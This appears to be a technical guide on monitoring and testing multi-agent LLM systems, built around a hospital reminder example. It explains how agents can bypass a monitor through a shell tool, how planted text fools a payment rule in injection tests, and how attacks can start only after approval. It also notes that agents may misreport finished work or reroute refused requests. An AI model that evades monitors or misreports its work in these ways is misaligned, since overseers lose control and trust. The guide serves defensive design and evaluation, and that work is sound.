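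This lets the monitor enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues call the main class renewal properties. A renewal property allows an endless run exactly when it allows infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings. The policy can therefore allow a temporary violation, such as a half-finished transaction, as long as the run keeps returning to an acceptable state.

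Suppose the hospital requires a note in the patient's record for every text. An editing monitor could hold the text until the administrator writes the note, and then release it. This works only if nothing that happens before the release depends on the text having been sent. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it.

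Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to agents whose actions take effect immediately, so the monitor must allow, block or replace each action at once. Such a monitor can enforce a spending cap, or a rule that nothing is sent after the user withdraws permission, but it cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It cannot take back a payment, and blocking every payment would also stop those that would have been confirmed. An editing monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. A developer can partly restore this ability to hold actions by having the texting function place messages in a queue that only the monitor can release.

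### Events a monitor can only observe

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it cannot stop the event that completes the violation. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore separate events a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks.

Their paper compares two rules with time limits. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can refuse the login, even though it could not prevent the failure. The other requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because the violation occurs when time runs out, and the monitor cannot keep time from passing.

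The same distinction applies to these illustrative rules for the hospital.

| Rule | Kind of property | Can a monitor enforce it by refusing actions? |
|---|---|---|
| No text after a patient replies "STOP" | Safety | Yes. It cannot control the reply, but it can refuse later texts |
| No text after 9 p.m. | Safety | Yes. It cannot control the time, but it can refuse the text |
| An alert reaches the nurse within 10 minutes if a patient reports symptoms | Safety | No. Refusing actions does not produce an alert |
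| Every patient on the list eventually gets a reminder | Liveness | No. The agents may never request one |

Basin and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a halting monitor can enforce a policy. Every violation must occur at an event the monitor can stop, a program must be able to decide whether the run so far can still comply, and a run with no events must comply.

Ordinary code could start a timer when the patient's message arrives and send the nurse's alert after nine minutes. This is much better than relying on an agent, but the hospital can guarantee only that the code will try to send the alert if it correctly recognizes a report of symptoms. Delivery still depends on the phone network.

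### A written guarantee for the hospital

Suppose the hospital allows 50 texts a night instead of 10, and the staff member chooses the recipients before leaving. The strongest honest guarantee would read roughly as follows:

> In every run, whatever the agents read or write, the monitor passes at most 50 texts a night to the phone company. Each text is the standard reminder for an appointment on the following day. It goes to the number on record for a patient on the staff member's list, and no appointment gets a second reminder.

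The guarantee deliberately covers what the monitor passes to the phone company, not what patients receive, because a text can get lost. It also refers to the number on record, which may be out of date. It holds under four assumptions.

**Every effect passes through the monitor.** No agent has another way to send a text. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security calls this complete mediation. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces the rule as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

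**The agents cannot alter the monitor**, including its code, its policy, its log and the staff member's list. If the planner can add names to the list, the monitor will follow its policy and still approve texts to people the staff member never chose.

**The monitor's record of events is accurate.** Kekatos and colleagues record events on a trusted path between the agent and its tools, so an agent under an attacker's control cannot misreport its actions. Facts the agents supply are still unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behavior, reports that models have invented user identifiers that got them past authentication checks. The hospital's monitor takes the phone number and appointment from the database, so the guarantee depends on the database being correct.

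**The policy matches what the hospital meant.** The earlier texting rule counted texts sent "today" and required an appointment "tomorrow". If a run starts at 11 p.m., the count resets an hour later, and the agents can send another 50 texts. After midnight, "tomorrow" means a different day, so patients with appointments that morning no longer qualify for reminders. The policy should instead set the dates when the run begins and keep one count for the whole night.

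A developer can look for such mistakes by asking what the written policy permits. In the method from Sistla and colleagues, whose test policy for Tether had 24 rules, the developer describes a bad outcome. A language model is then used to search for either a proof that the policy prevents that outcome or a sequence of events that leads to it. A developer who asked whether 51 texts could go out between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. would find the midnight error.

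A listed assumption can still be false. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explain that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that it is hard to prove a system meets it because someone has to anticipate every possible threat. They also warn that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. The hospital should therefore name a person to check each assumption, and to check again whenever an agent gets a new tool.

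### How a shell tool bypasses the monitor

Suppose a developer gives the analyst a shell tool, which runs any command on the computer, to sort spreadsheets. If the computer has a network connection and stores the password for the phone company's service, the analyst can send a text by running a command. The command bypasses the texting function, so the monitor's count stays at zero and the guarantee fails even though every rule in the policy is correct.

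The developer could have the monitor inspect shell commands too, but it would have to recognize every command that might lead to a text message. The agent could write a program that sends the text, schedule the program for later, or edit a file that another program sends. Schneider raises the same problem for a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, including those deep in the system.

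Removing the shell is safer. If the analyst needs it, the developer can run the shell in an isolated environment with no network connection, no password and no access to files that other programs act on. The monitor should hold the only copy of the phone company's password, so the company rejects requests from anywhere else. This extends the policy's default of refusing unlisted calls, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults.

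### Why separate limits do not add up

Now suppose two administrators send reminders, one for each clinic, and each has its own monitor with a limit of 50 texts. The hospital wants no more than 50 texts in total. Let a and b be the numbers of texts the two agents send. The monitors enforce

a ≤ 50 and b ≤ 50,

but the hospital wants

a + b ≤ 50.

If each agent sends 30 texts, both monitors have correctly enforced their separate limits, but the total of 60 exceeds the overall limit. Those limits therefore do not guarantee the overall one. They allow as many as 100 texts, and if the planner could start new agents, each with its own limit, there would be no fixed maximum.

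Schneider's theory explains the result. Monitors that run together enforce all of their individual policies, but no policy about a total that none of them tracks. Limiting each agent to 25 texts would keep the total at or below 50, but this rule is stricter than the hospital wanted because it would stop one agent at its 26th text even if the other had sent none.

To enforce the actual total, both monitors need to use the same count, and the check and update have to be atomic, meaning that no other request can use or change the count between them. Suppose the count is 49 and both agents ask to send a text at the same moment. If the monitors check and update the count in separate steps, both can read 49 and allow the texts, so 51 go out.

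```
in one database transaction:
    lock tonight's count
    if the count is 50 or more: refuse
    add 1 to the count
    record a reservation for this text
after the transaction succeeds:
    send the reserved text once
```

The second request now waits until the first has changed the count to 50, and the monitor then refuses it. A reservation counts toward the limit even if the program crashes before sending, so the hospital may send fewer than 50 texts that night, but never more than 50.

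### Decisions based on outdated facts

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization. A system allows an action based on facts that change before the action takes effect. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of one credit. Both requests are valid when the system checks them, but together they bring the team's spending to 11 credits. The transfers come from different accounts, so checking only the accounts would not reveal the conflict.

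Peng and Wu require every run to have the same meaning as one in which the actions happened one at a time, with each action checked against the facts as they stood immediately before it. Their system, MasuGate, protects only the facts that a particular decision depends on. A single lock around all actions would also meet the requirement, but it would make unrelated work wait.

Human approval lengthens the gap between checking a text and sending it, as when a text waits overnight for a staff member's answer. The monitor can reserve one of the 50 places for that text, but whether the patient will attend may change during the wait, so the monitor has to check the appointment again before sending.

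The second check can refuse safe actions if it looks for any change in the data. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on a real database while another program changed the data. Some changes made the planned action unsafe, and others were harmless. In the hospital, a canceled appointment would make a reminder wrong, but a new note about parking would not.

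| Check at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% |
| Do the conditions for the action still hold? | 0% |

In the main scripted test, none of the three checks let through an unsafe write, provided the software itself recorded the version number. When a program instead checked the conditions and then wrote the data in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. The researchers timed the competing changes to fall between those two steps, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

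Checking the conditions works only if the developer has listed all the important ones. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and all five got through. A version check also failed when it relied on a version number written by the model. Across the main set of recorded proposals from three models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes gave a wrong version number that happened to match the changed record.

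The hospital's monitor should check the appointment, phone number and count in the same transaction that reserves the text. The patient could still cancel the appointment just before the phone company delivers the text, so the written guarantee should refer to the appointment as recorded when the monitor reserved the text, not when the patient reads it.

### Ending a run without finishing the job

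A halting monitor cannot enforce "every run eventually ends" as stated, because that is a liveness property. It can enforce the safety property "no run has more than 20 rounds" by capping the number of rounds. The cap ensures that a run ends only if every round ends, so each model call and tool call also needs its own time limit. Without those limits, a run can hang in its third round and never reach the 20th.

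The monitor cannot guarantee that a task will be completed by a deadline. It can refuse all actions after 6 a.m., but it cannot ensure that every patient has a reminder by then. Schneider similarly distinguishes limits in seconds from limits in steps, because a monitor can prevent the program from taking another step, but time passes even after the program stops.

The round cap also allows a run to end with nothing done. The hospital's written guarantee does too, since sending no texts satisfies every limit on texts. More generally, a monitor that refuses everything satisfies any safety policy that allows an empty run. Ray shows the same problem in statistical guarantees, where a procedure for limiting a check's miss rate may meet its target by blocking every action.

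Ligatti and colleagues therefore require monitors to be transparent as well as sound. A sound monitor lets through only runs that comply, and a transparent one leaves complying runs unchanged. The hospital could add a second statement that the monitor passes on any text an agent requests if the text meets every condition and all the lookups succeed. This rules out a monitor that refuses everything, although the agents may still never request such a text.

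### Why secrecy depends on more than one run

Suppose the booking company must not learn whether a patient has diabetes, and the administrator emails the company to request a double appointment. A monitor cannot determine from this run alone whether the email reveals the diagnosis. It does if the hospital books double appointments only for patients with diabetes, but not if it books them for all patients.

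Checking whether the messages reveal the diagnosis to the company requires comparing two runs that are identical except for the diagnosis. If the company receives the same messages in both, the messages reveal nothing about the diagnosis. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Secrecy is one example. Another is a limit on the measured error rate, which is an average over all runs, so a monitor that judges one run at a time cannot enforce it.

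Halting can make secrecy worse. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs do not depend on it. If someone removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the system reveals the secret, even though each remaining run was possible before. Removing runs can never break a safety property. In the hospital, a monitor that blocked emails only for patients with diabetes could reveal the diagnosis through the missing emails.

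Monitors can still protect secrets by enforcing a safety property stricter than a ban on information flow, as provenance labels do when they restrict data by its source. According to Schneider, any monitor said to prevent information flow enforces a stricter policy, which is why labels also block harmless emails.

### Agents that belong to different organizations

Suppose the booking company replaces its staff with an agent that answers the hospital's emails. The hospital's monitor can check what the hospital sends and receives, but not what the company's agent does afterward. The hospital can therefore guarantee that no diagnosis field leaves through its email function, but it cannot guarantee that the company keeps the appointment details to itself.

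Separate limits are a problem here too, and there is no shared database to solve it. If the hospital and the company each allow one reminder per appointment, a patient can get two even when both monitors work correctly, because neither has a record of the other's texts.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides such systems into three tiers by who governs the agents.

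- Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent. The hospital can put all its agents behind the same monitor and change their rules whenever it likes.
- Under federated governance, several organizations agree on rules for a shared environment. The hospital and the booking company could agree that only the hospital sends reminders, or that both must use one service that keeps a shared count. Each organization then depends on the other to follow the agreement.
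- In open environments, no central authority governs the agents. A patient's personal AI assistant might answer the hospital's texts, for example. The hospital can limit what it tells the assistant and treat the replies as untrusted, but it cannot inspect the assistant or set its rules.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar difficulty in 1975, using the example of a tax adviser who receives someone's income details and must not pass them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They noted that few computer systems could control data after releasing it, and that contracts can provide some of the protection that software does not. The hospital's contract could require the booking company to keep logs and let the hospital audit them. This would help the hospital discover and respond to a leak, but would not stop the data from leaving the company.

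### Truthful messages and good judgment

No policy wrapper can guarantee that the agents' messages are true. The planner may report that all the reminders have gone out when half failed. The monitor's log is a better record of what the monitor passed on, so the morning report should come from the log instead of the planner's last message. The log cannot show whether a patient read or understood the reminder.

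A similar problem arises when a rule depends on meaning. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Code can check the recipient exactly, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the email contains personal data. If the hospital uses a classifier for this, it can guarantee that no email leaves without the classifier's approval, but not that no email contains personal data, because the classifier may be wrong.

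*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a more general gap between the safety of individual actions and the safety of a whole task, and finds that no current system reliably closes it at scale. Suppose the staff member accidentally selects last week's list, and some of the patients on it have another appointment tomorrow. The monitor would pass their reminders, and each text would satisfy the written guarantee, with the correct number and wording, but the patients the staff member meant to contact would get no reminder.

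## Testing the system before it runs unattended

A test can find a fault like the wrong patient list only if it compares the outcome with what the staff member wanted. Testing also has to measure how well the checks that depend on a model's judgment work, and show whether the assumptions behind the guarantee hold in the installed system. It is safest to start by listing the effects the agents can cause, replaying old runs, running new ones in an isolated copy, and breaking parts of the system on purpose, because these tests cannot hurt anyone. The agents should contact real patients only after these tests, and only a few at a time.

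### List the effects and decide what to count

The list should include every change the agents can make outside the conversation, by any route, including shell commands and files that other programs act on. For each change, the developer needs a record that neither the agents nor the monitor writes, such as the phone company's list of sent texts. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, the database itself logged every write, with the old and new contents.

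| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Harmful actions the check let through, divided by all harmful actions it judged |
| False-block rate | Harmless actions the check stopped, divided by all harmless actions it judged |
| Tasks completed | Tasks with the right final result, divided by all tasks |
| Share of effects checked | Effects with a matching approval in the monitor's log, divided by all effects in the outside record |

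The last measure matters because a check cannot catch an action that never reaches it. If a share *u* of harmful actions bypasses the check, and the check misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is u + (1 − u)m. If 10% of harmful actions bypass the check and it misses 7% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 16.3%. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, more than a third of all changes bypassed Claude Code's classifier.

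Some tasks should end in a refusal, so the developer should count those separately. In 79 of the simulated missions in Kekatos and colleagues' medical-evacuation study, no permitted route to the goal existed, so a correct monitor had to let the mission fail. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, likewise keeps safety scores separate from ordinary task scores, because good results on one could hide bad results on the other.

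### Replay recorded runs through the policy

In a replay, the developer feeds the log of an old run to the policy and notes which actions the policy would have stopped. No agents run during the test, so it takes little compute and is repeatable.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed public logs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of individually harmless tool calls. They checked the logs with MonPoly, a program that tests a log against rules about the order and timing of events. Their five generic rules required approval before any action that deleted something, switched off a protection, made a payment, sent data out, or changed a device or setting.

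| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

A policy that stopped 29% of harmless runs would be useless for a system left running overnight, and the researchers recommend these rules only for choosing which runs a person should review. They attribute the false alarms more to the logs than to the rules' logic. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, so nobody has a chance to approve anything, and none of the logs has timestamps. A rule against payments without earlier approval therefore forbids all payments. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

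A narrower rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. It reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44.0% under the generic payment rule to 24.0%, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The logs do not record which sources are trustworthy, so the rule accepted any text formatted like an account entry. When the researchers planted one such line naming the attacker, the rule accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. When they required the entry to come from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, none of the planted lines worked. The two versions gave identical results without planted lines, so replaying ordinary runs would not have revealed the flaw in the first.

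The hospital should therefore record provenance from the start. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event: time, agent, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted.

Replay also exposes ordinary mistakes. The researchers' pattern for approvals included "ack", which matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. But a replay cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal, so testing that requires a live trial.

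### Run live trials in an isolated copy

The test copy of the system should have invented patients, no real passwords, and a substitute phone service that records text messages without sending them. The developer can then score each run by checking the recorded messages. Having a language model judge the run from its transcript is easier but much less reliable.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares two ways of scoring 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, which also includes the airline desk used by Reddy and colleagues. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with the correct one, while a GPT-4.1-mini judge read the transcripts. When the judge scored a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that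 the benchmark failed.

Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations by hand and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of them. The judge passed all 11. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

A few lines of code also caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The code was bound to catch them, because an unexpected change was part of how those cases were defined. It missed 25 other conversations in which an expected change had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. The hospital's test should therefore compare each text's recipient and message with what the staff member wanted, not just count the texts.

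### Test the gates separately

Im also tested gates, which checked each change before the agent made it. In the strictest setting, a model compared the change with the evidence. If the change failed this check, the agent had up to two chances to correct it before the conversation ended. Without gates, 11.1% of conversations included a forbidden change, and the gates did not reduce this significantly. On retail tasks with GPT-4.1, 17 outcomes were right without gates but wrong with them, and 4 were wrong without gates but right with them. After correction for the study's eight comparisons, that difference could also be chance.

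One possible cause, based on the logs, is that the gate received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, a tool returned an order's status at character 950, so the gate did not receive it and rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of evidence. In another, the shortened history left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Im did not measure how much of the overall result this fault explains.

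These findings are compatible with the improvement on airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues reported. Their gates were ordinary code that read the database, whereas Im's relied on a model reading an abridged conversation. Neither study found a benefit on retail tasks, but only 0.8% of Im's retail conversations without gates included a forbidden change, so the gates had little to prevent. On airline tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without gates and 4 only with them. That difference was not significant, but Im's study could have missed a moderate benefit.

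A developer can find a fault like Im's by testing the gate on legitimate requests with long tool results and saving exactly what the gate receives.

### Break parts of the system on purpose

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a way to inject faults without changing the agents. Small pieces of code sit between an agent and its tools, models, checks and other agents, and cause a chosen fault at a chosen call. A separate record confirms that the fault occurred. The following tests are examples for the hospital.

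| Fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Nobody answers an approval request | The request expires and no text goes out |
| The monitor crashes before giving a verdict | No text goes out and the run ends |
| The monitor crashes after reserving a text | A restart does not send a duplicate, and staff get an alert |
| The reviewer's answer is empty | The texting function refuses |
| The lookup returns half the patients, with no error | The run stops because the count does not match the staff member's list |
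| An operator halts the run partway through | No further text reaches the phone service |

Agents handle incomplete data less well than obvious breakdowns. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent setups passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of tests in which the tool's data was faulty.

The checks can also work much less well on faults their designers did not expect. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. An enforced check reduced this to 1.7% for the six fault types it could detect. On six types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. Someone who did not write the hospital's checks should therefore choose some of the test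 faults.

### What a test with no failures proves

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In the test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.42%. But the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If all ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4.2%.

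The right figure probably lies in between. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard approximation, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. A pilot for *ClawsBench* measured a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of a task. At that value, the 720 attempts would be worth about 135 independent ones, for a bound of roughly 2.2%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found much less dependence, with a divisor of at most 1.15, but measured it between successive tasks instead of repeats of one scenario. A test with no failures cannot reveal its own correlation, because every result is the same.

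Treating repeated trials as independent can make the upper bound on an event rate far too low. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) withdraws a bound of 2.65%, calculated from zero events in 141 trials, because the trials covered only nine separate configurations, which support a bound of about 30%.

New scenarios are therefore more useful than further repeats. *R-BED* (2026) calculates that 29 independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an attacker who adapts each one to the last reply as a single trial. The bounds also apply only to situations like those in the test. If the hospital tests only English replies and finds no failures, it still has no bound on the failure rate for Spanish ones.

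### How misses add up

When a test does find failures, an interval shows how uncertain the rate is. Anthropic's classifier missed about 9 of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. For *k* misses in *n* cases, a common 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

This gives 9.4% to 29.7%.

The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of separate actions, just as it does with repeated attempts at one action. At the 7% miss rate that Anthropic reported on Apollo Research's attacks, the chance of at least one miss in ten independent dangerous actions is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Over the interval from 9.4% to 29.7%, the chance is 63% to 97%. If the ten actions resemble each other, the check is more likely to miss several at once. This lowers the chance of at least one miss, but the expected number of misses at a 7% rate is still 0.7.

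The risk of harm depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous and how often the check misses it. Suppose the hospital's agents make one dangerous attempt every 100 nights and the check misses 7% of them. The chance of harm is 0.07% per night, but about 23% over a year. The hospital can reduce that chance by improving the check or by giving the agents clearer limits.

### Attackers and changed models

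These calculations assume that future runs resemble the tests. An attacker can search for one message that gets through and then send it repeatedly, so the average over a set of test attacks is a poor predictor of the damage.

An attacker can also wait. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers one who does nothing until the system has passed its test. Suppose passing allows *H* further tasks with no inspection. Violations occur at rate *p* normally and *v* under attack, and an unattacked system passes the test with probability at least 1 − γ. The expected number of extra violations is then at least

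H(v − p)(1 − γ)

Suppose a system violates its rules on 1% of tasks normally and 50% under attack, and has a 95% chance of passing the test when it is not attacked. An attack that begins only after the system is approved would then cause about 47 extra violations on average over 100 tasks. A stricter test cannot prevent attacks from causing this many if unattacked systems still pass as often. In an experiment on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks that began after approval caused 1.98 additional violations per four tasks.

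Continued monitoring helps. When Singh added a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the agents also carried out fewer tasks.

Switching to a new model can change the figures even without an attacker. Across 22 models, the generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged from 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks. In the database tests by Zheng and colleagues, the check that relied on the model's own version number allowed unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions with Phi-4-mini, but in at most 1.1% with the Qwen and Gemma models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the rate was 14.8% in one batch of proposals and 31.7% in another.

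The hospital should lock the model version and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the policy. Im suggests using code to score new runs after each change and having people review only the cases whose result has changed.

### Release in stages

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticize the common practice of trusting an agent after ten approvals without a problem. By the formula above, ten trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. In the system their company develops, 13 of the 33 classes of action always need approval, however good the agent's record is.

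The hospital could release its night run in these illustrative stages:

1. **Shadow run.** The agents prepare reminders and the monitor records its verdicts, but staff send their own reminders as usual and compare the two.
2. **Approval of every text.** Staff approve each message. A message that the monitor passed and a person rejected counts as a miss, even though no patient received it. Otherwise a clean record might reflect only the reviewer's care.
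3. **Ten texts a night without approval.** Someone is on call, and staff read the whole log each morning.
4. **Fifty texts a night.** Staff read every refusal and a random sample of the texts that went out.

The hospital should decide beforehand how much evidence each step needs. It should count nights rather than texts, because one wrong list could spoil all ten texts sent that night. Thirty clean nights show only that fewer than about 10% of nights go wrong. The 300 texts sent over those nights would put the failure rate below 1% only if each text could be treated as an independent test.

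Every stage needs a way to stop the run even if the monitor has crashed. An operator could cancel the password for the phone company's service from a separate computer. Staff should practice this and count how many texts still go out, because canceling the password won't recall messages the company has already accepted.

### When a person should return

The hospital should also write down in advance what will end unattended operation. These signs and responses are illustrations.

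| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The phone company's records show a text that is missing from the monitor's log | Halt at once and find the route around the monitor |
| A harmful text passed the monitor | Require approval for every text until the repaired system passes its tests again |
| The monitor passes a forbidden test message addressed to the hospital's own phone | Halt at once, because the check is not working |
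| Refusals rise well above their usual number | Pause and read them, looking for an attack, a broken lookup or a bad rule |
| Agents keep rewording or rerouting refused requests | End the run and review the limits and tools they had |
| The model, a prompt, a tool or the policy changes | Return to the shadow run |
| Staff no longer read the log | Return to a smaller run that they will read |

A single missing log entry is enough reason to call someone, because it disproves the assumption that every text passes through the monitor. A rise in refusals needs a threshold. If the monitor normally refuses 2% of 50 nightly requests, it averages one refusal a night. Five or more would happen by chance on about 0.3% of nights, or roughly once a year, so five is a reasonable threshold. A fall in refusals can also be a bad sign, so the hospital should send the forbidden test message every night.

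The person who will return after the run should check the patient list and the job's limits before it starts. Afterward, they should read the refused messages and the texts that differ from what the staff member asked for.
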